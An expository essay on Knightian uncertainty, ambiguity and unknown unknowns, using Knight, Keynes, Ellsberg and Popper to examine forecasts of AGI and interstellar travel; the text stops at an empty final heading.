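# Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns in forecasting advanced AI, interstellar travel and other transformative technologies

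## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty in which a forecaster can list the possible outcomes but has no calculation or record of similar cases to estimate their probabilities. The American economist Frank Knight distinguished it from risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). With risk, people know the possible outcomes and can calculate or measure their probabilities, as they can with dice. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the forecaster has not thought of.

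Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns both come up when people forecast a technology before anyone has shown a working way to build it. One such technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about how far present systems are from it. Another is interstellar travel, which no known law of physics forbids, but nobody has built an engine that could carry people to another star within a lifetime. Forecasters still publish dates and probabilities for both, and how useful those figures are depends partly on the kind of uncertainty behind them.

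### Three ways to arrive at a probability

Knight came to the subject through a puzzle about profit. If everyone in a competitive economy could foresee the future, the price of each product would settle at its cost and nobody would make a profit. Chance alone does not create profit. In an example Knight took from the economist von Mangoldt, some of a champagne maker's bottles burst every year, but the fraction hardly varies, so the maker treats the breakage as a cost like wages and passes it on to the buyer. Fire insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a fixed cost for people who own too few buildings to average out their own losses. Profit, on Knight's account, comes from uncertainty that nobody can convert into a fixed cost. He therefore had to say which uncertainties those are, and he classified them by how a person arrives at the probability.

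Sometimes a person can calculate the probability of an outcome. The six faces of a perfect die have no relevant differences, so each has a one in six chance of coming up, and Knight thought it "merely ridiculous" to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. He called this *a priori* probability and said it hardly ever occurs in business.

An insurer can't calculate a building's chance of burning from first principles, so it counts fires among similar buildings instead. Knight called the result a statistical probability. It describes the group, and he doubted that anyone would confidently assign a "real" chance of burning to one particular building on one particular day. The accuracy of the rate also depends on how similar the grouped buildings are. No two are quite alike, so actuaries keep dividing their classes more finely and then adjust the rate by judgement for whatever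 the classes miss.

Then there are decisions like a manufacturer's about whether to enlarge his works. He can put figures on some of the factors, but the result is still an estimate, and he doesn't have enough sufficiently similar decisions to count how often they succeeded. He will still have a feeling for how likely he is to be right. Knight insisted that this is a separate judgement from the estimate, and that a person's action depends on it just as much. The person can express this feeling as a fraction, which makes it look like a probability, but Knight wrote that reading it as an objective chance is "meaningless and fatally misleading".

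In his next chapter Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which later writers called Knightian uncertainty. He saw every gradation between a homogeneous group of fire hazards and a unique exercise of judgement, and doubted that anyone ever meets either extreme, though the two terms are now often treated as a clean division. Because nothing is absolutely unique, a forecaster can always assemble a class of cases by relaxing what counts as similar. To assess a manufacturer's decision to extend a factory, for example, someone could tabulate how often factory extensions in general paid off, or how often the manufacturer's past judgements on all sorts of matters proved right. Knight believed people do the latter informally all the time when they decide whom to trust. It is therefore useful to ask how far a forecaster had to stretch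 the class to get enough cases, and whether a frequency from that class is still informative.

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article replying to critics of his book of the previous year, drew a similar line by listing cases. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense. The expectation of life is only slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. The uncertain matters on his list were:

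- the prospect of a European war
- the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead
- the obsolescence of a new invention
- the position of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970, then 33 years off

For these he saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote.

Keynes asserted this more than he argued it, and the items on his list differ in how hard they are to forecast. Long records of copper prices and European wars existed in 1937. A statistician could have computed frequencies from either record, but could not have shown that the conditions behind it would last another twenty years. Knight had already observed that confidence in the persistence of past proportions is itself a judgement. It is harder to forecast when a new invention will become obsolete, because the forecaster has to say something about its successor, which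 nobody has invented yet.

Keynes also observed that people who must act despite such uncertainty treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, take current prices as a correct summary of what lies ahead, and copy one another. Opinions formed this way can look settled for years and then change suddenly. Forecasters of new technologies may likewise agree closely only because they have read each other's work.

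### What a bet can reveal

A rival tradition holds that people already have the missing probabilities in their heads and that bets can reveal them. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by a person's readiness to act on it. Someone who would just accept odds of 2 to 1 on an event, for example, believes in it to degree 1/3. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a set of rules for consistent choice and proved that if a person's choices among bets obey them, an observer can work out that person's credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. The proof does not depend on any record of similar cases. For anyone who follows the rules, all of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties therefore become measurable and reduce to risk.

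In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a situation in which many sensible people do not follow the rules and do not want to. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Before one ball is drawn at random, the player chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
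|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Players very commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. Each choice looks sensible because the player takes the bet with the known chance. But no credence about black is consistent with both choices. Suppose the player has a credence *b* about black.

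1. Black and yellow together have a chance of 60/90, or 2/3, so the player's credence in yellow must be 2/3 − *b*.
2. Bet I wins with probability 1/3 and bet II with probability *b*. All the bets have the same prize, so a player who prefers I must hold that *b* is less than 1/3.
3. Bet III wins on red or yellow, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*), which is 1 − *b*. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3.
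4. A player who prefers IV must therefore hold that 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, which means that *b* is greater than 1/3.

No number is both below and above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the player would have no preference within either pair. A general dislike of gambling doesn't change this, and neither does a larger prize, because every bet still pays one of the same two amounts. The player breaks what Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets III and IV. Without the yellow column, bet III is identical to bet I, and bet IV to bet II.

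Ellsberg put these questions, and a version with two urns, to colleagues and other economists and reported their answers informally, without a controlled experiment. Some people had the opposite preferences, II over I and III over IV, which break the same rule. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, both later Nobel laureates, kept to Savage's rules or said they would. Others broke the rules, saw the contradiction and stood by their choices. Savage himself was among them when Ellsberg last tested him. An experiment by the economist John Chipman, almost identical to the two-urn version, gave similar results. The informal answers can't reliably show how common the pattern is, but they do establish what Ellsberg wanted to show, that some people who understand the rules decline to follow them here.

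Knight had guessed otherwise. He thought that a man who knows an urn contains red and black balls, but not how many of each, would have to bet as if the chances were even. Ellsberg pointed out that if this were so, Knight's distinction would make no difference to how anyone behaves, so Ellsberg's urn example supports the distinction better than Knight's does.

Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what distinguishes black from red. Ambiguity is a quality of the evidence, and it is high when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. He thought the results of research and development were likely to be ambiguous. He concluded that in ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

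Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as credences and revise them as evidence comes in, accept all these observations but deny that Knightian uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty. They think the common choices are a mistake, because the player has no more reason to expect black than yellow and so should give each a credence of 1/3 and be indifferent between the options in each pair. Howard Raiffa was drawn to the common choices himself but favoured more training in Savage's rules. Kenneth Arrow, quoted by Ellsberg, complained of Knight's version that "it is not clear how much is gained by the distinction".

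A reader commenting on *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attributes the mistake to misapplying a sound real-life habit of not betting when somebody else may know more than you do. This explanation is plausible, but it does not make the choices consistent. A player who suspects the organiser of putting in few black balls has a reason to set *b* below 1/3, but the urn has the same contents for both pairs of bets, so that player ought to take bet III over bet IV.

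A Bayesian can still grant that the credences of 1/3 for red and 1/3 for black differ in quality, even though they look identical as single numbers. A few sample draws could change the credence for black a lot, while nothing the player might learn about the mix of black and yellow would change the credence for red. The dispute over whether a forecaster should write down a single number anyway does not depend on whether Knightian uncertainty differs from risk in kind or in degree.

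### Outcomes nobody has listed

Ellsberg's player at least knows all the possible outcomes, since the ball must be red, black or yellow. Knight held that chance does no harm to a business if people know all the alternative possibilities and can determine the probability of each. His three kinds of probability concern the second condition. He wrote much less about what happens when the first one fails.

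Suppose the urn may also contain some number *n* of balls in colours that nobody has mentioned. The chance of drawing red is then 30/(90 + *n*), which is 1/3 with no extra balls, 1/4 with thirty and 1/6 with ninety. In Ellsberg's version, the player did not know the chances of black and yellow but did know the chance of red, which is now unknown too. Ignorance about weights can be limited to the outcomes it concerns, but leaving outcomes off the list makes every listed probability uncertain, because all the probabilities must add up to one and nobody knows how much of that total the missing outcomes should take.

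Writers often treat these two conditions as one. In their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King popularised that term for uncertainty that no probability distribution can represent, whether because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes or because nobody can say what the outcomes might be. The term is useful for arguing against false precision, but forecasters have to treat the two cases differently. Further study may improve the probabilities of listed outcomes, while forecasters have to search for missing ones or make some allowance in case the search fails. It therefore helps to keep "Knightian uncertainty" for listed outcomes without grounded probabilities and "unknown unknown" for outcomes missing from the list. Keynes's list in February 1937 included a European war, for example, but practically nobody had listed nuclear fission, which chemists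 in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 and which made a far more destructive kind of war possible.

"Deep uncertainty" is the broadest of these terms. It comes from policy analysis, where people have to choose a dam or an emissions target however little they know. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, define it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

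- the conceptual models that relate the main forces shaping the future to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

Knight's uncertainty falls under the second item. The first goes deeper, because two analysts with different models may not be estimating the same quantities. The third concerns what people want, so someone who only has to predict what will happen can leave it aside. The three items don't include unknown unknowns, but Lempert and colleagues discuss them directly afterwards. They write that factors quite unlike today's, and hard to imagine from present experience, may dominate the long-term future. They mention the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War as an event that forecasters failed to predict.

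The words "cannot agree on" add disagreement as a source of uncertainty, which neither Knight nor Ellsberg required. Two experts may confidently give precise probabilities of 5 and 90 per cent for the same event, and neither need feel uncertain in Knight's sense. A minister who has to act on their advice but cannot tell which of them is right still faces deep uncertainty.

### Four forecasts

A first example is the forecast that two fair dice will both show six. One of the 36 equally likely combinations is a double six, so the probability is 1/36. Nothing anyone could learn before the throw would improve on that estimate.

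Car accidents are another example of risk. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, and about 4,000 of them have made a claim in each recent year. If accidents strike drivers independently and the rate holds, next year's total will fall within about 125 of 4,000 in nineteen years out of twenty. The insurer can therefore price claims as a predictable cost, like the champagne maker's breakages. It knows much less about any particular driver. The 4 per cent rate describes the whole group, and a narrower group, such as drivers under 25 or drivers in one city, would have a different rate. Accidents still count as risk as long as the roads, cars and drivers resemble those in the record.

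An election falls somewhere in the middle. The ballot lists nearly every possible outcome, though a candidate may die or a court may void the result. The United States has held only sixty presidential elections since 1789, and the early ones, with a tiny electorate and no polls, are little help in forecasting the next. But a forecaster can check how far the final polls missed in the last dozen or so and use the spread of those errors to turn a three-point lead into a probability. This also takes judgement about which past elections are comparable, so two competent forecasters can look at the same polls and arrive at probabilities of 60 and 75 per cent.

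The last forecast concerns the first machine of a kind that nobody knows how to build, such as a ship that carries people to another star or, for those who think present methods will not produce one, an AGI. Forecasters cannot calculate its probability from symmetry, and they have no earlier cases to count. They can widen the class to "ambitious inventions" and count how many arrived within a century of the first serious proposal, but these inventions have little in common except that they were once new. Experts also disagree about the model. Some extend a trend, while others think the machine depends on a discovery that no trend would reveal.

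"Will such a machine exist by 2100?" has only two possible answers, which makes it look easier to forecast than the election, but we can't list all the ways each answer could come about. The answer is yes if somebody finds and follows a feasible path, meaning a sequence of discoveries and engineering steps that would produce the machine, so the probability of yes has to cover every such path. People have already proposed some paths, whose chances of success are uncertain in Knight's sense, but there may be others that nobody has thought of. Some obstacles may also be unknown, since a path that looks open today may run into a difficulty that nobody has got far enough to discover. A forecaster who says "30 per cent by 2100" has put some weight on all of these paths and obstacles, including the ones he or she could not name.

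## Stating the question and finding out what is unknown about the path

Nobody can judge an answer to "When will we have AGI?" right or wrong until people agree on what counts as AGI. A forecast question needs a definition, a date and a resolution rule, which states in advance who will settle the outcome and on what evidence. "When will we have interstellar travel?" has the same problem. NASA's Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, crossed into interstellar space in 2012, so on a loose reading we already have it. A better question is "Will a spacecraft with a living person aboard enter orbit around another star before 1 January 2200?" Even this question needs a rule on whether the deadline applies to the arrival or to its confirmation, because a radio message from the spacecraft would take more than four years to reach Earth.

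*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its assessment of any AI prediction with this kind of rewriting. One of its examples is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which a reader can't check without first working out what counts as one. Rewriting often shows that a claim rules out less than it seemed to. Bruce Edmonds, for example, showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so this result doesn't rule out AGI, although it sounds like it does.

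AGI is harder to pin down than a crewed starship because people already use the term for several different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, collect eight definitions of AGI and related thresholds. They include:

- systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT
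- systems that match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks
- systems that match a well-educated adult in each of ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory
- systems that can carry out nearly all of AI research and development themselves

A system could meet one of these definitions years before it meets another. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the ten-area test in 2025 and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. A forecaster also has to say whether the question is about the first such system in a laboratory, its widespread use, or its effects on society. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, but Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045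 may both be right.

Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer was 45 years for "high-level machine intelligence" and 120 years for AI that outperforms people at all jobs, although the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent. In a 2023 survey, the medians for a similar pair of questions were 2047 and 2116.

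Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided the term AGI in their survey at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked when AI systems could feasibly do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 50 per cent of these tasks within 10 years, 90 per cent within 25 and 99 per cent within 50. This question is clearer than one about AGI, but it still lacks a resolution rule. They also asked what share AI could do at the time, and the median answer was 21.5 per cent. Nobody had a count of tasks to check that answer against, and the forecasts will have the same problem when they fall due unless somebody starts counting.

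Prediction platforms write resolution rules, usually by choosing tests that a judge can check. Sarma and colleagues note that these tests are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and therefore easier to pass, so the platforms' forecast dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

### When some people say it has already happened

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in which four academics (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AGI had arrived. According to Johnson's description of the article for the University of California, they define general intelligence as breadth across many domains with strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, since no person is perfect or can do everything, and they don't require a body or a humanlike way of thinking. They set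 out increasingly demanding levels of evidence, from ordinary conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary scientific discovery, and hold that the leading models have passed the first two. They don't think a machine has to reach the last level, because few people ever do.

A reply, Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, treats intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, and calls the appearance of thought in these systems an illusion. Better test scores are unlikely to settle a disagreement like this, because much of it is about definitions. For the same reason, someone who said in 2020, without defining AGI, that it had an even chance of arriving by 2026 could now claim to have been right or wrong depending on which article they preferred.

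The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the term is useful despite this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain that hikers are about to climb. The haze thickens so gradually that nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud, but they were still right to plan for it by roping themselves together. The concept of the cloud was most useful while they were planning their route at the bottom, and least useful at the misty edge. Ord would set the bar for AGI a bit higher than Chen and colleagues do, but he agrees that it is already debatable whether we are in the cloud.

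For his own planning, Ord uses a later threshold, transformative AI, which he describes as the point at which AI causes changes on the scale of civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart. A vague threshold is still adequate for someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project, who mainly needs to know whether the world will change drastically before the project produces its benefits. But anyone who wants to compare or score forecasts has to choose one of Ord's examples and say how to measure it.

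### Five questions about the path

A clear question can still be impossible to answer well. The next task is to find out exactly what nobody knows, and five questions help with this.

| Question | Answer that leaves something close to risk | Answer that leaves deep uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Does known physics allow it? | Clearly yes, or clearly no | Theory doesn't settle the matter |
| Does a working example exist? | Yes, and people built it | No, or only in nature |
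| Does anyone know a path? | Yes, and the remaining steps resemble past work | No, or experts disagree |
| What would it cost? | Similar projects give a range | There is no design to price |
| Will anyone pay? | Somebody has committed the money | It depends on future politics, rivals or tastes |

The answers for a new undersea tunnel usually all come from the middle column. Engineers have dug others, so a forecaster can use those tunnels' delays and cost overruns to estimate when this one will open. A perpetual motion machine is also easy to forecast, because the conservation of energy rules it out. It could work only if physicists are wrong about one of their best-tested laws.

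A working example in nature shows that a technology is physically possible, but it may not help much in finding a path to it. People knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but the aeroplanes that succeeded had fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has.

The question about the path usually matters most. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need "grind" from problems that need "insight". Grind means applying work and resources with confidence that they will be enough, and people can often predict how long it will take. Their best example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power that came from thousands of engineers' separate efforts. Insight means an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have tried to prove for more than a century. More mathematicians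 might help, but no one can say how many more mathematician-years a proof would take. Most real projects need both grind and insight.

If nobody knows the path to a technology, nobody can estimate its cost either. Not knowing the path also leaves room for unknown unknowns.

Funding can make a date uncertain even when the path is well known. Nobody walked on the Moon in the fifty years after the last landing in 1972, although engineers knew it was possible and roughly what it cost. A forecaster in 1972 would have faced few technical unknowns, but Knightian uncertainty about whether governments would pay for more landings decades later.

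### Working out a path before anyone can build it

Sometimes people can answer the questions about physics and the path long before anyone can build the technology. Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics whether and how a technology could be built. Two of its best-known successes are in spaceflight.

Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, began *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) by ruling out alternatives to rockets. A small balloon carrying one kilogram of instruments to 27 km would need an envelope five times lighter than cigarette paper. A cannon 300 metres long could in theory fire a shell to 300 km, but the contents would weigh 1,001 times as much as normal while in the barrel. A rocket avoids this because it can accelerate gradually.

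He then worked out how fast a rocket could go, ignoring gravity and air resistance. Let *m* be the mass of the rocket without fuel, *f* the mass of the fuel and *c* the speed at which the exhaust leaves.

1. When the rocket throws a little gas backwards, it gains forward momentum equal to the mass of that gas times *c*. The gain in speed is this momentum divided by the mass of rocket and fuel still left.
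2. Each bit of gas therefore adds more speed than the one before, because the rocket keeps getting lighter.
3. Adding up all the gains until the fuel runs out gives a final speed of *c* × ln(1 + *f*/*m*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Because of the logarithm, each extra tonne of fuel adds less speed than the one before, while the rocket's final speed rises in direct proportion to its exhaust speed. Tsiolkovskiy calculated an ideal exhaust speed of 5.7 km per second for liquid hydrogen burning with liquid oxygen. At that speed, a rocket needs about three tonnes of fuel per tonne of everything else to reach the 8 km per second required for a low orbit. At 1 km per second, it would need nearly 3,000 tonnes. EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel* adds that he thought the black powder of his day inadequate and recognised how hard hydrogen would be to store.

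Tsiolkovskiy wrote that he had not attempted to solve the practical problems, and he could not have calculated a date from his equation. The first rocket to reach space did so 41 years later. It was a German V-2, paid for by an army that wanted a weapon. Few people outside Russia had read the article by then, and the American engineer Robert Goddard had repeated much of the work independently.

By 1945 Arthur C. Clarke could treat the rocket equation as settled. His magazine article *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945) proposed relaying radio and television from space. A satellite 42,000 km from the Earth's centre takes 24 hours to complete an orbit, so above the equator it stays over the same spot. Three such stations could cover the globe. Clarke calculated that one station could broadcast to its whole region with about 1.2 kW, and perhaps with as little as 50 watts. London's television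 service then used about 3 kW to cover a radius of less than fifty miles. He also calculated that a rocket would have to weigh 37 times as much at launch as when empty, which was possible only if it was built in stages.

His dates were less reliable. Clarke expected radio-controlled rockets in orbit in "a few more years", and reported that German engineers thought a comparable space station possible within fifty to a hundred years. The first satellite went up in 1957. Clarke later wrote in American Heritage that his relay idea was first realised in December 1958, when an orbiting missile broadcast President Eisenhower's Christmas message. A television satellite reached the 24-hour orbit in 1964. Clarke had also given his stations living quarters and a crew, which the real satellites did not need. In an epilogue he predicted that atomic-powered rockets able to reach even the remoter planets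 would probably arrive in less than twenty years. He had no design for one, and the first probes to visit Venus and Mars, in the 1960s, flew on chemical rockets. The article's conclusions from orbital mechanics held up far better than its predictions that depended on what engineers would invent or governments would fund.

### Adding AI to the calculation

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to shorten the wait for everything else. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, has argued that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a July newsletter from a research group that studies trends in AI, replies that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult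 these particular technologies are. Epoch AI proposes a procedure for finding out:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely, for instance a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can operate.
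3. Estimate how long those workers would take, or what resources they would need.

This amounts to exploratory engineering that also specifies the workforce. Epoch AI found only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

Epoch AI considers the objection that people have already done this. Economists have estimated what AGI would do to growth, but a growth rate can't be used to work out whether nanotechnology would exist. Others have pointed out that fruit flies double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but gives little reason to think factories would. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg studied self-copying probes in detail and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe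 within decades, but they did not vary their assumptions about AI workers.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for any of this to work. Epoch AI answers with the examples of Tsiolkovskiy and Clarke, but admits that it selected them to make the point and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. This is a serious limitation, because we can't calculate a success rate without counting the failures. Even Clarke's celebrated success came with a failure, his atomic rockets. Epoch AI also correctly says that showing a plausible route is easier than saying when the technology will exist, but the last step of its own procedure requires a length of time. Neither Tsiolkovskiy nor Clarke had a method for calculating that.

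Finally, critics say that nobody can model a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. That reasoning is sound, but if the billion experts would fail, a superintelligence might still find a route that neither they nor the forecaster thought of. Every forecast made this way also depends on the assumed AI arriving, so it is subject to the uncertainty about AGI too.

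### Whether present methods lead to AGI

Physics clearly allows general intelligence, because human brains have it. AGI therefore has a working example, which a crewed starship lacks. Some philosophers still doubt that a machine could have general intelligence. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that computers cannot match human thought. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas tacitly assumes a real computer program behaves more like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything provable than like a fallible person. Even without such doubts, engineers can't tell from the brain, which evolution produced, which method of building AGI will work.

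Investors are already funding AI. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes spending plans that include enormous data centres for AI. That funding could still dry up. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another "AI winter", and caution that some firms may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a rival. Estimates of the cost depend on the path, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, can give one because he thinks he knows the method. He said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

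The method is to train larger versions of today's systems on more data and computing power, with gradual improvements. Sarma and colleagues set out the case that this will be enough. "Scaling laws" are the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. They have held over several orders of magnitude, and supporters see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular point. Where data run short, supporters expect AI-generated data to help. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. In January 2026 Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, reasoning that systems good at coding and research help to build their successors.

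Sceptics think this approach will stall or lead to something other than advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world, a grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He wants systems that learn abstract representations by observation instead of predicting the next piece of text. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports that he still considers language models "not a viable path". A 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5's abilities were very uneven, with serious gaps in long-term memory. One estimate is that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Some sceptics add that present systems may be unable to invent a better design to replace them, in which case people would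 have to find it.

Neither case is conclusive. Scaling laws mostly describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody has established what level of prediction amounts to general intelligence. Much of the evidence of failure that Sarma and colleagues cite dates from 2021 to 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. No accepted theory settles the matter either. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics who believe AGI is here, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why they succeeded.

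Experts have misjudged the path to advanced AI before. In 1955, four leading researchers proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the most reliable-looking forecast available at the time. The group had built computers and founded information theory, and had broken the problem into sensible parts, but every part turned out to be far harder than they thought.

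Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from single training runs of $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and complete long tasks with many steps. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so higher scores alone won't show whether scaling is enough. If it is, AGI mostly takes sustained work, and forecasters can narrow the date by extrapolating computing power and spending, but those trends are of little help in predicting the date if AGI needs an insight that nobody has had.

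## Deciding whether to give a probability at all

A forecaster with a clear question still has to decide whether to answer it with a probability. Some people think a forecaster can't honestly give one when the answer depends on a discovery, because anyone who could foresee the discovery would already have made it.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. His argument goes as follows:

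1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. A theory of history that works like theoretical physics is therefore impossible, and historicists are looking for something that doesn't exist.

Most of the argument depends on step 2. Popper reasoned that if knowledge grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. A scientist who tried to predict his own future results would get the answer only by producing them, too late for a prediction. Popper accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, but such developments include any technology that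 nobody yet knows how to build.

The physicist David Deutsch built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it is about something nobody can know yet. Someone playing Russian roulette can't tell whether the gun will fire, but can work out how likely it is from the number of chambers and bullets. But the future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so Deutsch concludes that we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. On this view, a percentage for AGI by 2040 is a prophecy, however carefully the forecaster arrived at it.

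Even the person who knows a problem best may not know that a solution is near, as Andrew Wiles's experience shows. In June 1993 he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than 350 years old. Checking revealed a gap, which he spent about a year trying to repair. On the morning of 19 September 1994 he was close to giving up. He took a last look at his method to understand why it had failed, and suddenly saw that it would work together with an approach he had abandoned years before.

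Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a more public mistake in September 1933, when he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was thinking of experiments that fired particles at atoms, which used far more energy than they released because nearly all the particles missed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of a way round the problem. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, the reaction could keep itself going. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. The discovery of fission in uranium supplied the answer five years later, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

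Both stories support Popper's second step. Wiles could not have described the missing idea without having it, and Rutherford could not have taken fission specifically into account. However, a forecaster usually wants to know only how likely a discovery is or when it might come, and people can sometimes forecast discoveries without knowing what they will be. For example, the United States grants more than 300,000 patents a year, and a statistician can forecast next year's total fairly closely. That forecast works because there are so many patents, so it doesn't show how well anyone can forecast a single discovery.

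Wiles's despair is also weaker evidence against giving a probability than it seems, because some numbers would have been better than others even without any insight into the mathematics. For about a year he woke up every morning to a broken proof. A forecaster who gave him a 1 in 300 chance of repairing it each day would have been surprised once, about as often as they should expect. Nobody could have justified exactly 1 in 300 beforehand, but a forecaster who said 50 per cent every morning would have looked badly wrong within a week.

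Someone listening to Rutherford also had reasons not to put the chance of atomic power near zero. Physicists had known for about thirty years that atoms contain enormous energy. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and because it has no electric charge, a nucleus doesn't repel it. If Popper's argument rules out probabilities for future discoveries, it rules out Rutherford's confident "no" as well as an optimist's 50 per cent.

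Followers of Popper can answer that successful forecasters only extend discoveries that somebody has already made. Szilard knew about the neutron, and Dmitri Mendeleev had found the pattern of the periodic table before he correctly predicted the properties of several unknown elements. This answer has some merit, but it makes the claim that nobody can forecast a discovery very hard to test. If people reclassify every successful forecast as an application of old knowledge, the claim becomes true by definition. The answer also doesn't help with AGI, because experts disagree about whether AGI needs a new discovery.

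Popper and Deutsch are still right that a person waiting for an insight faces Knightian uncertainty, like someone playing Russian roulette without knowing how many chambers the gun has. Any probability the person waiting gives will only be a credence. Popper's logic doesn't show whether such a credence is worth publishing.

### Numbers with nothing behind them

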